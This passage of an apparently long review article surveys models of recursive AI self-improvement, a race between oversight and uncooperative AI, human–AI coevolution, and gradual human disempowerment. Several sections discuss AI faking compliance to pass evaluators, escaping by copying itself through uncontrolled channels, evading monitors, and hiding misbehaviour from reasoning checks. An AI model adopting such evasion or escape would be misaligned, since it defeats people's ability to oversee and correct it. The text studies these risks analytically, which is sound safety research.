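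Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. The agents approach it exactly as fast as they would the right one, and testing more variants only gets them there sooner. The population still recovers eventually, because reproduction depends on real outcomes and the lineage that behaves correctly outgrows the other. But if the target is only slightly wrong, recovery is very slow. With a target of 55% instead of 60%, their formulas imply that, in the long run, search with one variant cuts the evaluator's measured error tenfold about every 3 generations, while selection needs about 226 generations to cut the population's real loss tenfold.

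In Harris's model, even this slow recovery might not happen, because people decide which programs reproduce. If they use the same flawed test to choose variants and to allocate computing power, nothing independent of that test selects for the right behaviour. Developers could preserve some of the correction by allocating computing power according to results in actual use, which the agents' search didn't optimise.

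### Can AI research sustain itself?

These models assume that AI can design successors, but they don't establish how much faster AI research goes as a result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips. In their main feedback loop, gains in algorithmic efficiency make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of capability.

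The gain of this loop is the product of three numbers:

gain = r × u × s

- r is the return to research: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort that one more point of AI capability provides.
- s is the number of capability points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.72.

This gain describes acceleration. With outside inputs held constant, AI would keep improving at a gain below 1, but its growth rate would decline. At exactly 1, growth would be exponential, and above 1, the growth rate would increase.

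Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that s is about 6.5. For the gain to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude models to estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a gain of about 0.56. For a gain of 1, productivity would have had to increase about twelvefold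 over those 16 points. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and if the increase were only twofold, the gain would fall by half to 0.28. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold increase came from the last eight points, the gain over those points was about 1.1.

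The value of r is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the gain to about 1.2. However, tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with their value of s. If both were right, better algorithms alone would add 15 points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, even with growing computing power.

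Even if the gain exceeded 1, it might not stay above 1. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If half the cost of training came from a step that AI couldn't improve, making the other half free would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end at such bottlenecks. They also think that AI's progress could accelerate on easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, without AI becoming much more useful elsewhere. But their calculation leaves out a slower loop in which better AI brings in money to buy more chips.

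### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies have published several signs that AI does more of their research, but none of them measures u directly. Cunningham and colleagues report these:

- Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from its engineers' own estimates. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, the estimates were 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates may be unreliable, and a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI made experienced software developers less productive.
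- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This says something about its judgement, but not about how much faster a whole project goes.
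- At OpenAI, the share of research computing power spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. This is a measure of input, and a 100-fold increase could still leave a small share.

The last figure could even indicate a weaker loop. If research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed while algorithmic efficiency still only triples each year, r is below 1.

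### Capability against oversight

Faster AI research would be much less dangerous if people could still correct each new generation. The research group EleutherAI models a race between AI labour that helps them do so and AI labour that makes it harder. By its definition, AI behaves uncooperatively if a mature later audit would flag the behaviour and if the behaviour tends to make successor systems act in the same way. The model tracks three main quantities:

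- the share of AI labour that is uncooperative;
- coverage, meaning the monitors, audits and fixes that deal with known kinds of misbehaviour;
- the gaps in coverage, which widen as AI systems grow more complex and as uncooperative AI finds ways to evade detection.

Cooperative labour produces more cooperative labour and better coverage, while uncooperative labour produces more of itself and more ways to evade detection, so more of it survives the next round. Careless work by cooperative AI or by people can also produce uncooperative successors by accident. EleutherAI calls this leakage and assumes that uncooperative AI never accidentally produces cooperative successors.

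The central estimates start from audits and monitoring that find misbehaviour in about 2.5% of cases. If these checks catch half of all misbehaviour, the true rate is 5%. EleutherAI then infers that about 6% of development effort leaks. It assumes that uncooperative labour reproduces as well as cooperative labour and is twice as good at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring. Under these assumptions, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

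This bad outcome doesn't involve a gain above 1. According to EleutherAI's equations, fixes stop about a fifth of uncooperative work once the share has settled, and the loop's gain is about 0.84. Each turnover, new leakage adds about 4% of all AI labour to the uncooperative pool. When something keeps adding to a deviation, the deviation doesn't die out at a gain below 1 but settles at

inflow / (1 − gain) = 0.039 / (1 − 0.844) = 0.25

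A small, steady leak can therefore become a large, permanent problem without any runaway growth.

EleutherAI calculated how much each factor would have to change, with the others at their central values, to bring the uncooperative share below 10%.

| Factor | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the estimate |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour | About 30% less effective |
| Monitoring | About three times as much |
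| Speed of fixing known problems | About six times as fast |

Faster fixes alone can't bring the share below about 8%, since people can't fix problems they haven't found.

In the central case, AI contributes as much as people to AI development after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later. Nothing special happens when the two contributions are equal. EleutherAI concludes that developers shouldn't expect to reach a point where they can safely hand over AI research and relax, because oversight has to keep improving after the handover.

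Observed misbehaviour would give some warning. Of the futures that EleutherAI sampled, 35% ended well. That share was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI and human contributions became equal, and 29% among those where it was higher. But low observed misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety, because for every good future there was a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good future's level.

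The most important caveat is that EleutherAI's calculations count all present misbehaviour as uncooperative, as if all of it reproduced itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today. If only a tenth of it reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5%, well below the danger line. The model also keeps the leakage and reproduction rates constant, leaves out any response by developers or governments, and becomes unreliable when the uncooperative share is large.

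EleutherAI found support for one of the threat model's predictions in Anthropic's published results, where newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same AI models. But anyone who expects audits to improve would predict that, so it does little to confirm the rest of the threat model.

### Measuring the gain

The trend to watch in the research loop is how much more productive research becomes with each added point of AI capability. Current estimates differ widely. EleutherAI guesses that AI makes human AI developers only about 20% faster, which would put the gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation at about 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the estimate of a fourfold speedup.

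Laboratories could narrow this range by randomly assigning successive models to similar research teams with equal computing power and measuring how much each team improves algorithmic efficiency. If productivity rose by more than about 15% per point, and r and s hadn't fallen, the gain would have passed 1. Faster AI progress alone wouldn't show this, because laboratories keep adding staff and chips. Accelerating growth in algorithmic efficiency while both stayed constant would be much stronger evidence. To separate the effect of AI from that of added staff and chips, outside researchers would need figures that laboratories don't publish, including how much of their research budget they spend on running AI models.

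The oversight loop should be measured differently, by how many new cases of uncooperative behaviour each existing case causes in the next generation, after fixes. EleutherAI recommends estimating this reproduction number for every known route, including contaminated training data and AI that copies itself. If the combined number were above 1, uncooperative behaviour would keep spreading even if developers stopped all accidental leakage. EleutherAI also wants developers to preserve old models and the settings in which they worked, so that later audits can find what earlier ones missed.

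## Human and AI populations that depend on each other

In Harris's model, people decide which programs get computing power, but the programs don't affect how many people there are or how well people choose. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, let each population affect the other's growth. They start from the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao find that dependence favours kindness only if people reward the machines that help them, and that both the dependence and the rewards can disappear.

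The model is theory without data. Lo and Zhao chose its parameters for illustration and warn against reading the results as forecasts.

### Helping as insurance

In this model, a lineage consists of many running copies with the same inherited policy. The policy sets the probability, f, that a copy is helpful rather than self-directed in each cycle of training and deployment, which might last three months to a year. Each copy chooses independently. A helpful copy, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned", spends part of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. A self-directed copy puts all its earnings into making more copies.

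Occasionally a shock, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a power failure, strikes every copy in the lineage at once. After that, a copy has successors only if someone restores it. People restore some copies and prefer those that helped, and the lineage may also be able to restore its own. If people give no other rewards, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

growth(f) = p × ln[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − cf)]

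- p is the probability of a shock in any cycle.
- s is targeting accuracy: people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- H is the number of successors a copy gains if people restore it.
- A is the number it gets from the lineage's own restoration.
- m is the number of successors a self-directed copy has in a normal cycle.
- c is the fraction of those successors that a copy gives up by helping.

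The equation averages logarithms because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so one bad cycle can cancel many good ones. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, p is 0.05, m is 2, c is 0.10 and H is 1. People target perfectly (s = 1), and the lineage can't restore itself (A = 0). The equation then becomes

growth(f) = 0.05 × ln f + 0.95 × ln[2(1 − 0.1f)]

| Copies that help | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, shock | Average successors per copy | Long-run growth rate |
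|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | Extinct at the first shock |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.87 | 0.565 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.558 |

A lineage that never helps has the most successors on average, but the first shock destroys it. A lineage in which every copy helps loses nothing in a shock but grows 10% less in every normal cycle. A lineage in which half the copies help grows fastest, and after 100 cycles with five shocks it is about 5.3 times as large as the one in which every copy helps.

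Biologists call this kind of insurance bet hedging. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that about one cell in a million is dormant in a fast-growing *E. coli* population. Dormant cells don't multiply, but they can survive an antibiotic and restart the population. Lo and Zhao extend a general model of such choices from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), but they have no evidence yet that AI lineages hedge this way.

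### Two thresholds

The share of helping that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The term containing 1 − s reduces it because people mistakenly restore some copies that didn't help. The term containing A/H reduces it because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of people.

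Setting f* to zero gives the two thresholds. Selection favours some helping only if

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

or, equivalently for a given accuracy, only if

A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, even when the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours helping only if people target helpful copies with more than 74% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, selection favours helping 38% of the time, and at 80%, 18% of the time. At 70%, it favours no helping, even though people still restore helpful copies more than twice as often as self-directed ones. If targeting is perfect, helping disappears once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches 53% of the human capacity.

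Rarer shocks make both conditions harder to meet. With a 2% chance of a shock per cycle, the minimum accuracy rises to about 86% and the maximum for self-restoration falls to 20%. More reliable infrastructure would therefore weaken this incentive to help.

Copies have an incentive to help people only if people favour the copies that helped. General benefits to people don't create this incentive either. If helpful copies make people richer, and richer people restore more copies of every kind, self-directed copies gain just as much without giving anything up.

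They could also reward helpful copies in normal cycles. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal successors, selection favours constant helping whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. If accuracy (s) is 90% and helping reduces a copy's successors by 10% of the normal number (c), a reward of 12.5% is enough, even if shocks never happen.

### Backups, crowding and free riders

A lineage might spend its earnings on backups that restore it after a shock. In the example, each unit of earnings spent on helping yields 10 units of human restoration after a shock (H/c). If spending on backups yielded more than 10, selection would replace helping with backups entirely. The change is abrupt because both kinds of spending protect against the same shock, so selection keeps only the one that yields more per unit of earnings.

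Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total amount. When the number of copies doubles, the human restoration available per copy halves, while the lineage's own capacity per copy stays the same. If that capacity starts at 10% of the human capacity, helping disappears once the AI population has grown slightly more than fivefold. Shocks can shrink the population and bring helping back for a while, but helping is lost permanently if the AI population can keep growing without human restoration.

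This crowding depends on the kind of restoration people provide. Replacement chips used in one data centre aren't available to another, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao use the fixed total for this result and assume elsewhere that restoration works like a patch.

People may also stop targeting. Working out which copies helped takes effort, and if everyone enjoys the benefits whether or not they made that effort, people who don't bother do slightly better and targeting dies out. If some people in the example target perfectly and the rest restore copies at random, at least 49% of people must target before selection favours any helping. Targeting can last if those who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already target. If too few do, a drop in targeting makes the AI less helpful, which gives those still targeting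 less reason to continue.

Lo and Zhao treat targeting as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears over human generations. Real people can change their habits in a week, and governments can pay inspectors from taxes. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models a faster version of the problem as a repeated game between users and developers, in which users show trust by checking less. In this model too, the cost of checking largely determines whether developers build safe systems, so the paper recommends keeping that cost low. The two models support similar policies, but neither paper tests how real users behave.

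### Some helping may not be enough

Selection can favour some helping without favouring enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao describe human population growth by

human growth = g + w[fb − (1 − f)d]

Here g is growth without AI, b is the benefit from helping, d is the harm from self-directed activity, and w is the influence of AI, which increases with the number of copies per person. If w can increase without limit, people need f to be above d/(b + d). For instance, if helping does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the share f must be above one third.

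The table applies this requirement to the earlier example with perfect targeting, varying only the lineage's ability to restore itself.

| AI restoration capacity, relative to human capacity | Helping favoured by selection | Human population in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Grows |
| 10% | 40.5% | Grows |
| 30% | 21.5% | Dies out |
| 60% | None | Dies out |

Between about 18% and 53%, AI keeps helping people, but they die out anyway. Evidence that AI systems still help would therefore offer little reassurance unless someone had also compared the benefits with the harms.

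To see how often selection favours enough helping for people to survive, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, all with AI that couldn't restore itself and people who gave no rewards in normal cycles. Some helping survived in 7.9% of the combinations, but only 2.4% had enough for people to survive. With a reward of 20% in normal cycles, that 2.4% rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they aren't probabilities of human survival.

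The extinction result also depends on AI continuing to grow faster than the human population. Like substrate-needs convergence, the model includes no limit on expansion from shortages of chips, energy or land. In the 30% row of the table, the human population would still grow if a chip shortage stopped AI growth while w was small enough to keep the net harm below g.

### AI that needs people to recover

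Dependence can protect people even when it doesn't make AI helpful enough. Suppose AI can't restore itself, and people's ability to restore it falls to zero as their numbers do. If self-directed AI harms people, their numbers fall and they can restore fewer copies. Later shocks then destroy more of the AI population, which reduces the harm and lets people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the human population doesn't shrink towards zero, as long as AI's influence on human growth has an upper limit.

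In one simulation, AI helped people 20% of the time, but people needed it to help 32% of the time. The AI population grew and the human population declined until shocks reduced the AI population. The human population then recovered, and the AI population began to grow again.

This is a weak form of safety. The proof allows human numbers to fall very low, perhaps repeatedly, and the model has no minimum size below which a population can't recover. In reality, a few scattered survivors might die out before the next shock.

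The protection may also disappear once AI can restore itself. In another simulation, AI could restore itself well enough to keep growing without people, while people's capacity to restore it increased with their numbers. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting point. In 52% of them, helping rose above the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. In one successful run, five shocks struck during the first human generation and held AI back while people became numerous enough to influence it. In an unsuccessful run, only one shock struck in that time, and the human population then declined towards zero.

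### When a stronger penalty backfires

People don't have to rely on rewards while they still decide which systems run. They can deny computing power to systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty, π, the fraction of its successors that a system loses when evaluators judge it self-directed. They compare four types of AI, leaving out shocks and rewards:

- Self-directed AI serves itself openly. Evaluators recognise it with probability 1 − e, where e is their error rate.
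- Compliant AI really helps, at cost c, but evaluators wrongly penalise it with probability e.
- Display AI serves itself and pays a cost to look helpful, so evaluators never penalise it.
- Escape AI pays a cost to copy itself through channels that people don't control, which also avoids the penalty.

Compared with an unpenalised self-directed system, growth is multiplied by 1 − (1 − e)π for self-directed AI and by (1 − c)(1 − eπ) for compliant AI, where e is the error rate, π is the penalty and c is the fraction of growth lost by helping. For display and escape, growth is multiplied by 1 minus the fraction each one loses. In Lo and Zhao's example, the error rate is 10%, and helping reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%.

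| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance grows faster than the other strategies when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, the penalty slows self-directed AI less than helping would. Above it, evaluators' mistakes harm compliant AI so much that display, or faking compliance, becomes the better choice. Display does better than escape here because it reduces growth less. If escape reduced growth by only 12%, it would take over at penalties above about 22%. If either display or escape reduced growth less than helping does, compliance would not grow fastest at any penalty.

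Better evaluation can remove the upper limit. If the error rate in the original example drops to 5%, compliance beats display and escape at any penalty, even a total ban on copying.

The upper limit also depends on the strong assumption that evaluators wrongly penalise a tenth of the systems that really help but never catch one that only pretends to. If they penalised both equally often, helping would be the better strategy at every penalty, because it reduces a system's payoff less than pretending does. A harsh penalty therefore backfires only if fakers look more compliant than genuine helpers, which is plausible when fakers adapt to the test. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led models to hide the misbehaviour.

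Penalties also require people who can evaluate and restrict AI without its help. Lo and Zhao expect people to lose that ability if AI seldom fails, since staying independent takes resources and is rarely useful. In one of their examples, people keep enough independence to enforce compliance only if the chance of a serious AI failure is at least about 12% per human generation.

If control ends, the helping it established may last for a while and then fade. In three simulations with 50 AI cycles per human generation, helping averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, although selection eventually favoured only 20% to 48%. The median time to approach those levels was 12 to 45 human generations, or very roughly 300 to 1,300 years. AI behaviour soon after control ended would be a poor guide to the eventual outcome, but people would have centuries to respond.

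Developers still control which AI systems they release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions show that people can select among AI systems, but not whether they are selecting systems that comply or systems that only appear to.

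### Assumptions that carry the results

The results depend most on these assumptions:

- Helping costs a lineage more than people pay for it. Many companies already earn money from useful AI, and in the model such payments could favour constant helping. The insurance argument matters mainly for services that nobody pays for or can judge.
- Shocks destroy copies that nobody restores. An ordinary outage stops an AI model but leaves its weights in storage. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of failures like those in their model.
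- Copies choose independently. Copies with the same weights might all make the same choice, which would rule out a mixture within a cycle. In the main example, every copy would then help if AI restoration capacity were below about 16% of human capacity, and none would help above that.
- People reward individual copies. OpenAI held back a whole model, not just the copies that had misbehaved. If people restored or abandoned entire lineages, helping in half of all cases wouldn't necessarily save half the copies, and the growth equation would have to change.
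- AI behaviour adapts at once when conditions change. Most of the results on joint evolution use this shortcut, although the simulations of life after control show that adaptation can take centuries.

### Measurements and an experiment

Researchers could already estimate several of the model's quantities in small systems.

| Quantity | Possible measurement | Result that would count against the model |
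|---|---|---|
| Shock frequency | Count failures that stop every copy of an AI model and require restoration | Failures almost never affect a whole lineage |
| Self-restoration | Shut down an isolated cluster and count the agents that return without human work | Agents that restore themselves easily still evolve to help, without other rewards |
| Targeting accuracy | Have operators choose which agents to restore, when only the experimenters know which ones helped | Helping evolves equally well when operators choose at random |
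| Cost of helping | Compare the earnings of otherwise identical agents with and without the helpful behaviour | Helping pays for itself, so it needs no insurance |
| Cost of display | Build agents that pass the evaluation without helping, and record the computing power they need | Compliance keeps winning under harsh penalties, even though undetected faking is cheaper |

Testing the insurance mechanism requires an experiment in which selection can act. Researchers could adapt Pilgrim and colleagues' market by giving each agent's prompt a heritable probability of performing a costly service. Random shocks would remove every agent the experimenters didn't restore, and the experimenters would vary how accurately they favoured agents that had helped. With the parameters of the main example, helping should settle near 50% at perfect accuracy, 38% at 90% and 18% at 80%, and disappear at 70%. If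 helping settled at the same level in every condition, including a neutral one with randomly chosen parents, the mechanism would have failed the test.

The original market's 25 rounds would be too few, because at a shock rate of 5% they would contain only one or two shocks. A population of 20 would also be too small, because the model assumes enough copies for chance differences between them to average out.

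*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* requires that cells be genetically identical, that changes in their environment be unpredictable, and that lineages be able to switch back and forth between states. Tests of AI agents could also apply these criteria by using the same model and prompt within each lineage, hiding the timing of shocks, and checking that helpful copies sometimes have self-serving descendants and self-serving copies sometimes have helpful ones. Otherwise, a mixture of two fixed types could be mistaken for bet hedging.

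*Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, includes experiments with neural networks, but they concern a different choice, between performing a task and following rules of conduct.

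## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems have a reason to help people only while they need people to restore them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because none of them can function without people. If AI took over people's work, that reason would disappear, and people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system sought power.

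### Two kinds of influence

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because institutions need their work, attention and consent. For example, a government that ruins its people loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

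In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of total spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and, by spending their wages, determine most of what the economy produces. If AI replaced workers, people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over production.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out when their community failed. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could harm people badly and still thrive. In a state, soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and rulers have to consider the risk of revolt. Automated police and armies would weaken both checks.

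Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get food, land or energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw about a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. This was a personal estimate, given without a calculation. He expected automated industries to become able to sustain an economy without people.

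### From wages to taxes and back

Kulveit and colleagues describe the parts of one important loop at different points in their argument. Put together, it runs:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because their rivals do so and cut costs. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for workers, but face few such costs for AI.
2. Wages make up less of national income, so the state gets less of its revenue from workers and more from AI profits.
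3. The state loses less by neglecting its citizens' education and political rights, and more by displeasing AI companies.
4. AI companies use their wealth to lobby for favourable rules, while the state invests less in people's skills.
5. Workers become less competitive, and firms replace more of them.

To see how the incentive in step 3 changes, suppose a state taxes wages and profits at the same rate. If wages are 60% of national income, neglect that lowers wages by a tenth costs the state 6% of its revenue. If wages are only 20%, it costs the state 2%.

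The evidence for step 3 comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil. Their governments need little from most citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one after becoming a major exporter, which shows that a large outside income need not destroy existing institutions. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, however, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a state that no longer needed taxes on wages.

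Nobody has measured this loop's gain. Suppose it is 0.5, so that when wages' share of national income falls by one percentage point, the political response lowers it by another half point, which leads to a further drop of a quarter point, and so on. The total loss is then two points. If AI progress alone would have reduced the share from 60% to 30%, the loop would reduce it to zero. As in EleutherAI's model, steady pressure can cause a large loss even when the gain is below 1.

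The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed. But citizens would then get their income from a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people would be protecting their economic position by relying more on their political influence, which is also under pressure.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs at least these assumptions:

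- AI outcompetes people in nearly every role, including management, government and companionship.
- Institutions follow their incentives, and those that resist lose ground to those that don't.
- Votes and laws don't protect people for long once institutions stop needing them.
- Influence lost in one domain weakens people in the others more than those domains help them recover it.
- Nobody coordinates a halt in time.

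The word "nearly" in the first assumption matters because a small group of indispensable workers could have a lot of leverage. For example, a strike by a few thousand dockworkers can close a country's ports. But such workers might use their leverage only for themselves.

Competition also has to be strong enough to override what owners and officials want. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect strong competition, such as firms' need to match their rivals' speed and states' fear of military weakness. But they don't estimate how much a firm or country would lose by keeping people in charge. The size of that loss matters because many might accept losing 1% of output, while few could withstand losing 50%.

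### Harms that build up

Institutions could also decline by becoming fragile. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly causes ruin, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. Surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war.

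One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to the rest. Interconnection explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. She also leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which society can't recover, so the model doesn't yet predict when a shock would push society past it.

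Bales argues more specifically that harms could make each other worse because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. In his account, unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, and repeated emergencies could exhaust the money and staff available. Rich people could protect themselves and so have less reason to act, and disinformation could make it hard for anyone to agree on what to do.

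An example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose society can repair 10 units of harm a year, and cyberattacks and disinformation each cause 6. Society could fully repair the harm from either one alone, but the two together leave 2 units unrepaired in the first year. If each unrepaired unit reduces the next year's repair capacity by half a unit, capacity falls from 10 to 9, then to 7.5, 5.25 and 1.9, and is gone in the sixth year, even though new harm stays at 12 units a year.

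Bales acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside, so his model doesn't estimate whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

He thinks this kind of polycrisis could end in extreme concentration of power, in an AI takeover that a healthier society would have prevented, or in what he calls systemic control loss, which closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Under systemic control loss, AI systems might compete to advance the narrow interests of different groups, or pursue measurable targets such as economic output in ways that harm wellbeing.

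Under gradual disempowerment, the economy could grow quickly and public services could improve while people lost influence over institutions. Kasirzadeh and Bales instead expect societies to recover more slowly from each new shock, so good economic figures would count against their models more than against gradual disempowerment.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, developers could make so many copies that wages fell to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Some people would therefore stay rich, and their spending would determine which cultural products succeeded.

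The critic concludes that every convincing version of the model either depends on misaligned AI (AI that doesn't do what people want) or ends with a few people holding power over the rest. The critic guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI leaving all humans powerless.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough to preserve human influence. They cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. This is a good example of owners losing their position, but the entrepreneurs were also human, so it doesn't show that humans as a whole could lose control of capital. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make too many decisions, too quickly, for owners to check.

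The two outcomes might feel much the same to someone who owns no capital and holds no office, but the disagreement affects which remedies would work. Spreading the ownership of AI companies could help a great deal if the danger is that a few people will own everything. If AI systems stop serving even their owners, however, the new owners couldn't direct them either.

The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish or incompetent, and an AI that understood their interests might serve those interests better than they could. This is reasonable as long as people can take the decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens once an institution has no reason to let them do so.

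### Why nobody might correct the drift

Owners who kept their wealth would still have to notice the danger and act on it, and the critic thinks they would. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the people who run them could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The critic can't see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies would all lose power under these conditions.

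Kulveit and colleagues agree that AI could help, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep pace with faster institutions. But they don't think aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions is enough, because every system could do as its user asked while competition between users produced a result nobody wanted. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make a coordinated response harder. A country that held back alone might protect its citizens' influence but fall behind economically.

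The critic, trying to strengthen the model, gives a more concrete reason why advisers might fail. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who let slightly misaligned AI act freely get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Truthful advisers are still available, but most people don't believe them, and the cautious minority controls less each year.

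This version requires AI that is misaligned enough to waste resources but not enough to seize power. The critic doubts this would last, because companies would have millions of AI systems working on alignment, and these would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be seriously misaligned. The critic assumes companies would use the solution, but they might not, since customers in the same scenario don't want a more truthful product.

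Voters might also correct the drift. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive a large part of public spending in many democracies, which counts against the argument. They can vote, and politicians compete for their support. But pensioners are a minority in a society that still needs workers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Nobody has observed how long voters keep their influence when hardly anyone's work is needed.

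The critic thinks that because the process is gradual, people could wait until they understood it better and then respond with the help of powerful AI. Waiting improves people's information, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it also reduces their leverage. For example, a strike would cost employers less in the tenth year of automation than in the first.

### Resistance and conflict

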